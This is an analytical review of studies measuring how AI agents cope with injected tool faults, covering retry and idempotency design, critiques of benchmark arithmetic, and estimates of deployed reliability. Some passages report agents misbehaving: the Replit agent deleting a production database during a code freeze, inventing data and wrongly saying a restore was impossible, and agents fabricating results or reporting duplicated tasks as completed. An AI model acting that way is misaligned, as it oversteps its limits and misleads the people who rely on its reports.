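Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, provide a better test of training, though not on unfamiliar faults. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The model handled customer service tasks for a simulated shop. Some tasks could be completed by retrying, and others only by switching to another tool. In others, every route was blocked and the agent was supposed to hand the task to a person.

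The injector disturbed 40% of calls to tools that weren't blocked, up to a limit of five disturbances per run. Chen and colleagues compared the training with a memory that they added to the prompt. The memory lists alternative tools, gives rules for retrying and escalating, and records how often runs recovered from each error. On 402 shop tasks that they had kept out of training, the results were:

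| Qwen3-4B | No faults | With faults | Reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 44.2 points |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.1 points |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 28.4 points |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 23.1 points |

The training closed about 6 points of the gap and the memory about 16, and neither noticeably lowered fault-free performance. However, the memory benefited from reliable feedback that an agent in use seldom gets. After each test task, the software updated the memory with the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

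The skill also transferred poorly to other work. Under faults and without the memory, the model trained on shop tasks scored only 2.7 points higher than the untrained model on airline tasks and 1.5 points higher on a separate function-calling benchmark. All these tests used the same nine types of fault as the training.

Training on the model's own mistakes can help too. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a second model explain each failed call, then let Qwen3-8B practise several recoveries from that point. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose by 5.7 points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. The failures were mostly the model's own incorrect calls, which are a different problem from broken tools.

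Adding faults to training can make an agent worse if done carelessly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated random "tool not available" errors on up to 5% of its tool calls during training, but at 10% its performance without faults fell. Chen and colleagues used far more faults without such a loss, perhaps because they mixed in fault-free runs and introduced the harder cases gradually.

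Whether training prepares an agent for new kinds of fault therefore remains largely untested. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), another study of training on failed calls, acknowledges that its tests cover a limited set of failures and omit others, such as partial tool outages.

### A harness that diagnoses faults

A simple harness responds to every error in the same way, usually by repeating the call. Babu and Agrawal built one that first infers what kind of fault has occurred and then picks a remedy from a fixed list:

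| What the harness observes | First remedies |
|---|---|
| A timeout or a refusal for too many requests | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool |
| The tool rejects the arguments | Repair the arguments |
| The retrieved information is out of date | Search again or try another source |
| Two results contradict each other | Check an independent source |
| The agent repeats itself without progress | Return to an earlier step, or stop |

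The harness tries small, local repairs before making a new plan. It limits the number of attempts, and a verifier checks the result before the harness accepts it. If the harness reaches the limit, it returns a partial answer with a warning, asks a person for help, or stops.

Babu and Agrawal compared this design with four others at fault rates from 0 to 50% per step. Their measure of cost is the average number of calls to tools, the model and the verifier:

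| Strategy | Success, all fault rates | Success, fault rates of 40% and 50% | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| ReAct-style loop | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Diagnosis and targeted remedy | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

Retrying alone provided 24.4 of the 28.7 points that the full system gained over the fixed sequence. Adding diagnosis provided the other 4.3 but used 45% more calls than retrying alone. Diagnosis helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the full system succeeded in 94.0% of runs and retrying alone in 85.3%, but with five attempts the rates were 100% and 99.2%.

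The faults in this test were also well suited to retrying. Even when the injected fault made a tool "unavailable", retrying alone recovered 64% of the runs, so the tool must often have become available again. Diagnosis should matter more when a tool stays broken and the harness has to find another.

The test provides little evidence about language models because a program simulated the model's decisions. Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the rules for diagnosing them. The strategies may also have faced different faults, because the random seed for each fault depended partly on the strategy, though Babu and Agrawal describe the faults as matched across strategies.

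A small follow-up test used a live model on 15 tasks, with two runs per task. Retrying, replanning and the full system each succeeded in all 30 runs, so the test couldn't show any benefit from diagnosis. In a further comparison, switching off the verifier lowered the number of successful runs from 30 to 29.

The verifier seems to help more against silent faults. In the simulated test, it raised success from 82.4% to 100% when tools returned plausible wrong answers. However, it checked answers against the benchmark's success criteria, which a deployed verifier wouldn't have.

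A more realistic checker can use only the evidence available during the run. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a second language model to compare the agent's work with what the tools returned and send back corrections. In tests with real files and a real database, agents without this monitor recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and 6% to 26% of faulty runs ended with the agent confidently making something up. The monitor increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrications.

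### When a retry pays twice

A retry can turn a harmless fault into an expensive failure. Suppose the small company's agent tells the bank to pay a €700 invoice. The bank pays it, but its reply never arrives, and the harness sees only a timeout. What happens next depends on how the harness and the bank handle repeated requests:

| | Plain retry | Status check | Request key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | The bank pays €700 | The bank pays €700 | The bank pays €700 and stores the key "invoice-318" with the result |
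| After the timeout | The harness sends the request again | The agent looks at the list of payments and finds the €700 | The harness sends the request again with the same key |
| Outcome | The bank pays another €700 | The agent sends nothing more | The bank recognises the key and returns the first confirmation |
| Total paid | €1,400 | €700 | €700 |

Plain retrying is a common default. *PALADIN*'s stored remedy for a timeout is to retry with increasing pauses, without checking whether the action has already happened. That is safe for reading a balance but not for making a payment, which could go through twice.

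Checking for an earlier payment before retrying prevents a duplicate only if that payment is already visible. Suppose a slow network delays the first request for 90 seconds. The agent receives a timeout after 30 seconds, checks the list of payments, finds none and sends a second request, which the bank carries out. Then the first request arrives and the bank pays again. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that an empty list could mean the request failed, is still pending, or was completed but isn't listed yet.

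Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem when a service doesn't accept keys and a request can be delayed for any length of time. The first request might be lost for good or only delayed, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed request takes effect. An agent that always gets the invoice paid must eventually send a second request if the first is lost. It will therefore also send one if the first is delayed long enough, and pay twice.

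Newer models are good at status checks, which makes them vulnerable when a request is still on its way. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. The six most capable models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, since the agent saw no error and had nothing to check.

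Agents duplicated fewer actions when a service offered no list of past actions than when it offered an unreliable one. Without a list, they mostly asked a human operator and duplicated 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they had a list, which they trusted. Agents usually didn't notice the mistake, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Li then changed only the services, so that every one of them accepted keys. For four models, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell sharply:

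| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The service completed half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The bank would then treat the retry as a new payment. The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and reusing it for retries.

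The key has to stay the same when a payment is retried but differ between separate payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If the harness recomputed this key for each attempt, a retry just after the end of a time block would get a new key and could pay the supplier twice. Two separate payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one block could also get the same key, and the bank would ignore the second. A key tied to the invoice number avoids both problems.

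Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a proposed internet standard for these keys lets each service set how long it keeps them. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours and a stalled job resumes after a weekend, the retry makes the payment a second time. The longest possible delay between attempts must therefore be shorter than the time the service keeps the key.

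If a service doesn't accept keys, waiting before the check can help, but only if the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed request in Li's test took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds let agents complete 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour let them do so for only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

### The gap belongs to the whole system

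These experiments make it hard to attribute a reliability gap to the model alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap under brief faults depended on a few lines in the prompt, and Qwen3-4B's gap depended on whether the harness gave it a memory.

In Li's tests, three production harnesses and a minimal one performed almost identically with the same models, and the choice of harness explained at most 3% of the variation in duplicates that Li's statistical analysis could account for. But adding a layer that automatically repeated failed calls, as many software libraries do, reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%. Although the retry layer in the Princeton test hid most brief faults from the model, the same kind of layer around a payment tool would create failures that the model had no chance to prevent.

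Fault tolerance also depends on the rules of the service the agent calls, such as whether it accepts keys. For faults that a status check could resolve, the model explained 53% of that variation and the service's rules explained 30%. For requests that were delayed or delivered twice, the service's rules explained 81% and the model 8%, so replacing the model would do little to reduce these failures for a company whose bank doesn't accept keys.

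## Why do published gaps range from almost nothing to more than 40 points?

Most agents in Princeton's tests kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults were injected, while two *HB-Eval* papers by Adam, an independent researcher, report gaps of 42.9 and 46.7 percentage points. Some tests of particular faults found larger losses, such as ToolMaze, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 71 points when tools briefly returned wrong values. But Adam presents the *HB-Eval* figures as a general measure of how far benchmarks overstate reliability, so how they were calculated matters more.

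### A success rate minus a recovery score

In the first study, from December 2025, Adam compared three agent designs on 500 tasks from logistics, healthcare and coding. Two were ReAct and Reflexion, which Gupta also tested. The third, AP-EDM, is Adam's own and reuses strategies from successful past runs.

| | Success rate | Recovery score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 85.2% | 42.3% | 42.9 points |
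| Reflexion | 82.6% | 76.8% | 5.8 points |
| AP-EDM | 88.7% | 94.2% | −5.5 points |

The abstract reports a 42.9-point gap for "baseline architectures", but only ReAct has a gap that large. The other baseline, Reflexion, has a gap of 5.8 points.

The subtraction also mixes two scales. The success rate counts every completed task as 1, while the recovery score counts it as 1 if the agent recovered within two steps of the fault and as 0.5 if it took longer. An agent that completed every task but always recovered slowly would score 50% for recovery and appear to have a gap of 50 points.

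ReAct's recovery score of 42.3% could therefore mean that it completed 42.3% of tasks under faults, if every recovery was quick, or 84.6%, if every recovery was slow. Its success rate under faults is between 0.6 and 42.9 points below its nominal capability.

The source of the success rates is also unclear. The paper's procedure injects a fault into each of the 1,500 runs. But the success rates and recovery scores can't come from the same runs, because AP-EDM's recovery score is higher than its success rate, and no run can earn more for recovery than for success. Adam probably also carried out fault-free runs that the paper doesn't describe.

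### Three methods and 14,000 evaluations

The second study, from June 2026, used three methods:

| | Trajectory method | Constraint method | Closed-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 6,000 | 4,998 | 3,002 |
| Models | Six open-weight models | Five open-weight models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Judge | The tested model | The tested model | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Reported gap | 46.7 points | 12.5 points | 7.6, 10.6 and 22.5 points |

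Adam defines five metrics:

- **Failure resilience** is 1 for a recovery within two steps, 0.7 within five steps, 0.4 after repeated attempts, and 0 for no recovery.
- **Planning efficiency** is the smallest possible number of steps divided by the number taken, with a 20% penalty for each broken constraint.
- **Intentional recovery** is the share of successful recoveries in which the agent looked up a similar past case and applied it.
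- **Traceability** is GPT-4o's rating of the agent's reasoning, from 1 to 5.
- **Consistency stability** measures how steady efficiency and intentional recovery are over the last 100 runs, and whether failures are becoming more common.

In the trajectory method, a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.70 for failure resilience and at least 0.50 for planning efficiency. An agent that completes the task after repeated attempts fails because it scores only 0.4 for resilience. But an agent that breaks two constraints can pass, since its efficiency can still be as high as 0.6, even though the paper's formal definition of success requires the agent to satisfy every hard constraint. The paper also doesn't explain how a fault-free run gets a resilience score when there is nothing to recover from.

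The constraint method combines automatic rule checks with a judge's score, and a run needs at least 0.70 to pass:

score = 0.6 × rule checks + 0.4 × judge

The tested model judges its own work, so a plan that scores only 0.5 on the rule checks passes if the model gives it full marks. Adam acknowledges this but says the judge has only 40% of the weight and agreed with the rule checks 87% of the time. The closed-model method avoids self-judging by using Llama 4 Maverick as the judge.

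In the constraint method, an answer scores zero if the software can't read it as structured data. In the closed-model method, formatting problems left Gemini 2.5 Flash without usable results in four of the five domains, so its 22.5-point gap comes from cybersecurity alone. The results table lists Gemini's average gap as 4.5 points, which is 22.5 divided by five, as if the four missing domains had gaps of zero.

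All three methods inject faults into 80% of trials. Adam describes this as deliberate stress-testing and doesn't claim it matches any real deployment. The five fault types are tool failure, corrupted context, random noise, an adversarial injection, and a "cascade" that combines an adversarial injection with corrupted context. The last two involve an attack, which most fault-injection studies leave out. In the constraint method, cascades carried a penalty of 21.6 points. If that penalty is relative to the other faults, and all five types were equally common, removing cascades alone would shrink the 12.5-point gap by about 4 points.

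### What does the 36.2% count?

The 46.7-point gap is the difference between 82.9% success without faults and an "operational reliability" of 36.2%. The paper's formula defines operational reliability over faulty trials only, but its statistics suggest that the 36.2% covers all trials. For example, the margin of error for a model that scored 36.2% is ±2.98 points, which fits the 1,000 trials each model received. With only the 800 faulty trials, it would be ±3.33 points. If the 36.2% does include the fault-free trials, the success rate under faults, S, must be lower:

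36.2 = 0.2 × 82.9 + 0.8 × S

S = 24.5

82.9 − 24.5 = 58.4 points

The constraint method's results support this reading. Its average success rate across five domains was 66.2% without faults and 53.8% with them. Weighting these at 20% and 80% gives 56.3%, which matches the average of the five models' published reliability scores.

However, the paper also counts 1,800 successful recoveries in the trajectory method, or 37.5% of its 4,800 faulty trials, which is much closer to 36.2% than to 24.5%. In the results by domain, success under faults averages 41.1% across the six domains, for a gap of about 42 points. The trajectory method's gap could therefore be 42, 47 or 58 points, depending on which published figure is right.

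Three of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, scored exactly 36.2%. Adam treats this as the main evidence that models with very different architectures share a structural bottleneck. But even if the three had the same true success rate, they would all get the same number of successes in independent sets of 1,000 trials only about once in 2,500 times. The figure is also the average of the other three models' scores, which were 42.2%, 35.5% and 30.8%. These coincidences suggest an error in the table, such as an average entered in place of individual results. Adam says that all 14,000 evaluation records are public, so checking them could show whether the table is wrong.

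### Do the three methods agree?

Adam argues that the gap can't be an artefact of one method, because independent methods converge:

- The trajectory and constraint methods give overall reliabilities of 36.2% and 35.6%, a difference that is not statistically significant.
- The closed-model gaps of 7.6 and 10.6 points are close to the constraint method's 12.5.
- Emergency response has the largest gap in both of those methods.
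- The cascade penalty is similar, at 21.6 points in the constraint method and 22.5 in the closed-model method.

The first argument fails on the paper's own figures, because the five models in the constraint method average 56.3%, not 35.6%. The gaps also differ, averaging 46 points in the trajectory method and 12 in the constraint method across the five domains that both cover. Adam attributes the difference partly to mathematics, which only the trajectory method includes and where the success rate without faults is very high. But mathematics also has that method's smallest gap, 20.2 points, so including it lowers the average. The difference is more likely to arise because the trajectory method counts slow recovery as failure, though the two methods also tested mostly different models.

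The three methods are less independent than the paper claims. It says they share no models, but Llama 3.3 70B appears in both the trajectory and constraint methods, with scores of 42.2% and 32.1%. All three also use the same five fault types.

The agreement between the constraint and closed-model methods is more convincing but also limited. The 22.5-point cascade penalty is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o's was 9.4 points and Gemini's was 7.5. Claude's average gap of 10.6 points comes mostly from emergency response, where it fell from 100% to 65%. Its gap across the other four domains averages 4.5 points.

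Many of the failures may have had little to do with faults. GPT-4o's overall score was 45.9%. If this combines fault-free and faulty trials in the same way as the constraint method's scores, GPT-4o succeeded in about 52% of trials without faults and 44% with them. Adam also repeated 100 failed runs from each of GPT-4o and Claude, adding only a reminder of the task's constraints, and 85 of GPT-4o's and 92 of Claude's passed. Evidently the models could follow the constraints but hadn't. The size of the gap depended heavily on the instructions, as it did with the warning in ToolMaze's prompt.

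Nobody has yet published an independent replication of these results. Adam lists outside reproduction of the 14,000 evaluations as the first priority in a $400,000 funding request.

### How test design changes the gap

A tester can get almost any gap from the same agent by changing the test. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks when its tools work, makes five tool calls per task and recovers from 90% of the faults it meets. If each call has a 10% chance of a fault, the formula from the section on consistency gives:

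S = 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^5 = 85.6%

Its reliability gap is 4.4 points. The table shows what happens when the tester changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Score without faults | Score with faults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85.6% | 4.4 points |
| The harness tries each call up to three times | 90% | 90.0% | Under 0.1 points |
| The tester requires success in three runs out of three | 72.9% | 62.7% | 10.2 points |
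| The fault rate rises to 30% | 90% | 77.3% | 12.7 points |
| A success counts half if the run had a fault | 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 points |
| Faults are silent, and the agent recovers from only 30% | 90% | 62.6% | 27.4 points |
| Faults make 30% of tasks unsolvable | 90% | 59.9% | 30.1 points |
| Tasks take 50 calls instead of five | 90% | 54.5% | 35.5 points |

The agent handles any given kind of fault equally well in every row, and only the row for silent faults assumes a different recovery rate.

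Studies can also define the fault rate differently. Babu and Agrawal apply theirs to each tool step, so at a rate of 30%, a task with five steps has an 83% chance of meeting at least one fault. Adam's 80% is the share of trials that contain a fault. The proportion of disturbed runs is therefore similar in the two tests, even though the stated rates are 30% and 80%.

The mix of faults can affect the gap even when a study covers several kinds. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, all but 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were permanent, so the large loss it reports provides almost no evidence about brief faults.

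### Ratios, caps and small tests

An agent that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both keep 0.90 of their successes, but their gaps are 9 and 4 points. The gap is more useful for estimating how many additional tasks will fail. The ratio is more useful for comparing how agents cope with faults, because an agent can't lose a task that it would have failed anyway. The two are related by:

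gap = C × (1 − ratio)

GPT-5.2's gap on GAIA was only 13 points, even though its ratio was 0.62, because its clean score was just 33.2%. An agent with the same ratio and a clean score of 90% would have a gap of 34 points.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* caps this ratio at 1, which can exaggerate the average loss. Suppose faults do no harm to an agent that normally solves 15 of 26 tasks, but by chance it solves 13 in one test with faults and 17 in another. The uncapped ratios are 0.87 and 1.13, which correctly average 1. The cap lowers the second ratio to 1 and the average to 0.93, so the agent appears to lose 7%.

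The size of this bias depends on how much results vary by chance. If an agent had a 60% chance of solving each of the 26 airline tasks and faults did no harm, its expected capped ratio would be about 0.93, based on five clean runs and one run with faults for each task. Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so their results vary less and the bias is smaller. The bias is also smaller on GAIA because it has 165 questions. Even so, the cap could explain much of why the Princeton agents averaged 0.97 rather than 1.

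A test with 26 tasks is also too coarse to detect small gaps, since each task is worth 3.8 percentage points. Suppose that in every 100 pairs of clean and faulty runs, the agent succeeds only in the clean run 15 times and only in the faulty run 10 times. The true gap is 5 points, but a tester would need nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running each airline task once with faults and once without gives only 26 pairs.

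### The main results side by side

The table gives one result per study, except for the second *HB-Eval* study, which has a row for each method. Differences between rows reflect the measures and faults as well as the agents.

| Study and agent | Faults | Rate | Measure | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, GPT-5.5 on GAIA | Brief, mostly signalled | 20% of calls, before automatic retries | Accuracy | 62.8% | At least 62% |
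| Gupta, ReAct | Brief errors and altered answers | 17.5% of calls | Success rate | — | 7.5 points lower |
| Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Brief errors and delays | 60% of calls | pass^3 | 70.8% | 56.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | Brief, signalled | Planned for each run | Success rate | 77.0% | 49.0% |
| Babu and Agrawal, simulated agent with targeted repair | Seven types of detectable fault | 40% and 50% of steps | Success rate | — | 97.3% |
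| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, all agents | Mostly permanent errors | Nearly every call in most runs | Quality, from 0 to 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Blocked tools | All routes but one | Accuracy | 51.9% | About 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, untrained Qwen3-4B | Mixed, with some tools blocked | 40% of calls to unblocked tools, up to five per run | Success rate | 64.3% | 20.1% |
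| *AgentCheck*, five agents | 12 types, including attacks | One altered response per run | Pass rules for each fault | — | 64% to 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, average on τ²-bench | Failed, wrong or irrelevant results | Tuned to do the most harm | Success rate | 64% | 42% |
| Rousseau and colleagues, GPT-5 nano | Irrelevant, false or untrustworthy documents | Every document | Correct answers | 83% | 41% |
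| Yin and colleagues, six agents | False confirmations, stale pages and visible errors | Every altered site | Success rate | 56% | 33% |
| Adam, first study, ReAct | Six types, including attacks | Every faulty run | Success rate, then graded recovery | 85.2% | 42.3% |
| Adam, trajectory method | Five types, including attacks | 80% of trials | Resilience and efficiency | 82.9% | 36.2%, as published |
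| Adam, constraint method | Five types, including attacks | 80% of trials | Rule checks and self-judging | 66.2% | 53.8% |
| Adam, closed-model method, GPT-4o | Five types, including attacks | 80% of trials | Pass rate with an outside judge | About 52% | About 44% |

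## Do losses under injected faults predict reliability in deployment?

Nobody can predict an agent's reliability in deployment from a reliability gap alone, because the gap doesn't include how often the agent meets faults in use. An estimate also needs the share of tasks that meet each condition, such as working tools, a brief outage or stale data:

R = w₁ × S₁ + w₂ × S₂ + … + wₙ × Sₙ

Each w is the share of tasks done under one condition, and each S is the success rate under that condition. The shares add up to 1.

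Suppose an agent that handles invoices completes 90% of tasks when its tools work and 30% when one of them fails. If 2% of tasks meet a fault, then

R = 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8%

The 60-point gap in the test becomes a loss of 1.2 points in use. If 30% of tasks meet a fault, then

R = 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 30% = 72%

and the same agent loses 18 points. Adam's figures for "operational reliability" come from tests with faults in 80% of trials, so they could apply only to services that fail about that often.

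The share of tasks that meet a fault can also change which agent is the better choice. Take a second agent that completes 88% of tasks with working tools and 80% with a fault:

| Tasks that meet a fault | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 2% | 88.8% | 87.8% |
| 3.8% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 72.0% | 85.6% |

A company that doesn't know what share of its tasks faults affect can start from the loss it is willing to accept. If it can accept a loss of 2 points from the first agent, faults can affect at most 2/60 of tasks, or 3.3%. It then only has to find out whether faults in its services affect more tasks than that.

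### From failed calls to affected tasks

Service operators usually count failed calls, but the formula needs affected tasks. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median request took two tool calls, while one request in ten took 30 or more. If 1% of calls fail, independently of one another, the chance of meeting at least one fault is:

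| Request | Tool calls | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 30 | 26% |
| 99th percentile | 113 | 68% |

At the same fault rate, a typical request is therefore close to the first worked example and a long one is close to the second. Using the average of 10.8 calls per request would overestimate the share of requests that encounter a fault, at 10%, because a few very long requests raise the average.

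Developers can limit agents' exposure to faults by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of production agents run for at most 10 steps before a person intervenes (cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026). If each step makes one tool call and 1% of calls hit a fault, a 10-step run has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one. The person may also notice a failure before it does damage, which a test of the agent alone would not count.

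### How often do real services fail?

Some of the clearest production figures concern calls to the language model itself. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, published in April 2026, uses records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

| | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls that returned an error | 5% | 2% |
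| Errors due to rate limits | 60% | Almost a third |
| Calls that hit a rate limit | 3% | Roughly 0.7% |
| Calls with any other error | 2% | Roughly 1.3% |

Rate-limit errors fell to about a quarter of their earlier rate within a month, so even a measured fault rate can go out of date quickly. A Datadog press release (2026) gave the failure rate as nearly 1 in 20, which matches February's rate but not March's, which was much lower.

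These figures can't simply replace the fault rates in tool tests, because when a call to the model fails, the model never runs and the harness has to handle the error. As a rough comparison, though, error rates of 2% to 5% per call are well below the 20% that the Princeton team injected and the 60% in Claw-Eval's harshest setting.

Public tools can be far less dependable. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) began with a weekly check of 1,869 remote MCP servers over three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The paper's introduction describes 20.7% of servers as unavailable, but that is the fall in percentage points, and 48% were not working by the end. The sample came from keyword searches of a public hosting platform, so it probably includes many abandoned projects. A company would usually replace a server that had been down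 for weeks.

Tools that still work can also change. In the release histories of 515 MCP servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. In the same study's benchmark, which simulated such changes, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent in long-term use will probably encounter such changes at some point, even if its services never go down.

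Researchers could now calculate fault rates from public records. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls from coding agents working on public GitHub projects, including the result of each call and the sessions that failed. The paper doesn't report a fault rate, and calculating one would require separating tool faults from correct reports of a problem, such as a test program finding a bug in the code. The rate would also mostly describe one harness, because GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs. Most of the calls read files, edit them or run commands inside a temporary workspace, so they may fail less often than calls to a bank's or an airline's systems.

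Incident reviews show what causes incidents but not what share of an agent's tasks met a fault. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in services that run language models into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. The fault mix that MCP-Injector took from public repositories does not show the share of tasks affected either.

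Testers can also run agents on live services and accept whatever faults occur. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gives the example of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses production MCP servers with real rate limits and mismatched data formats. Testers then don't have to guess a fault rate for those servers, but they still choose the tasks, and the faults will differ from day to day.

### Has anyone checked the predictions?

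None of the experiments that produced the published reliability gaps compares its scores with the same agents' later performance in deployment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to document and test agents at banks. It lists as an open research question which test measures best predict real incidents and how well agents recover from them.

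To check this directly, the company would need records of live tasks that show whether each one encountered a fault and whether it succeeded. It could then compare the success rate of the affected tasks with the rate from its test. An outage would provide a natural experiment, since many ordinary tasks would encounter the same fault at once. Without such a check, the weighting formula could give a wrong estimate even though its arithmetic is sound, because the success rates from the test may not carry over to deployment.

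The success rate with working tools may also differ between the test and deployment, and an error in that rate can easily outweigh the effect of faults. Suppose faults affect 2% of tasks and, with working tools, the invoice agent completes 85% of a company's real invoices instead of the 90% it managed in the test. R then falls by 4.9 points, which is four times the loss from the faults.

### Failures with every tool working

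Many failures in deployment happen without a fault. An agent can misread a policy, guess what an unclear request means, or take a destructive action that it has permission to take. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Making the chatbot's tools time out would not test whether it could state the airline's policy correctly.

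Evidence from software development suggests such failures are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their work with coding agents. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

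An objection doesn't always mean the task failed, since many users were particular about details, and a model judge gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100. The team read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions. The most common problems, neither of which is obviously the result of a broken tool, were that the user ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful, or that the agent did work unrelated to the request.

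An agent can do serious damage through a tool that works correctly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

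The agent had also invented data and reports before the deletion, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register. After the deletion, it told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but the restore worked.

As far as these accounts show, the database simply carried out the agent's commands. A test that made the database time out and counted the finished tasks would have missed the problem. However, the agent's explanation mentioned "panicking" in response to empty queries. If a query had wrongly returned nothing, the incident would have started with a silent fault, and *AgentCheck* found that agents handle empty results badly. But an agent's later account of its own actions is weak evidence, and this agent was also wrong about the restore.

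A broader fault test could cover this case by giving an agent permission to delete data, ordering it to change nothing, returning an empty result, and checking whether it obeys. Replit, however, responded mostly by limiting what a mistaken agent could access. Fortune reports that the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. With the databases separated, the same command would have destroyed only a development copy.

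### When rare faults matter

The case for ignoring rare faults is that they cause few of the failures. In the first worked example, faults affect 2% of tasks and 11.2% of all tasks fail, but 9.8 of those 11.2 percentage points come from tasks without a fault. A company that wants fewer failures overall should probably improve the agent's performance on fault-free tasks first.

But an annual average can hide an outage. Suppose the company gives the agent 100 invoices a day. If faults are spread evenly, about 11 invoices fail each day. If all the faults fall in one outage, it lasts about a week (2% of the year), with 70 invoices failing each day during the outage and about 10 a day during the rest of the year. R is 88.8% in both cases. Staff who can correct 11 invoices a day may not manage 70, and they may need the agent most during that week.

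Real faults tend to occur together. Datadog describes how several applications in one organisation can use up a shared quota of model calls during a busy period. Their agents then retry, which adds to the load and can turn a short burst of errors into a sustained failure.

Manufacturers testing self-driving cars in California report both the distance driven and each exit from self-driving mode, so the rate of exits per mile can be calculated. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 exits reported by four companies between 2017 and 2019. The monthly counts had about three times the variance that independent events would produce for Pony AI, and about twice for Waymo. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once the analysis allowed for this extra variation, the trend could have been due to chance. A company with only a few months of fault records for an agent could likewise mistake chance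 variation for a change in reliability.

R also treats all failures as equally bad. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation, such as an unauthorised action, by its average severity, and warn that a few failures of agents may be catastrophic even if most are harmless. The same calculation works for failed invoices. Suppose the company handles 10,000 of them, 2% of which meet a fault, and an ordinary failure costs €20 of staff time. One in every hundred failures under a fault also leads to a large wrong payment and costs €50,000 instead:

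| | Working tools | With a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 9,800 | 200 |
| Expected failures | 980 | 140 |
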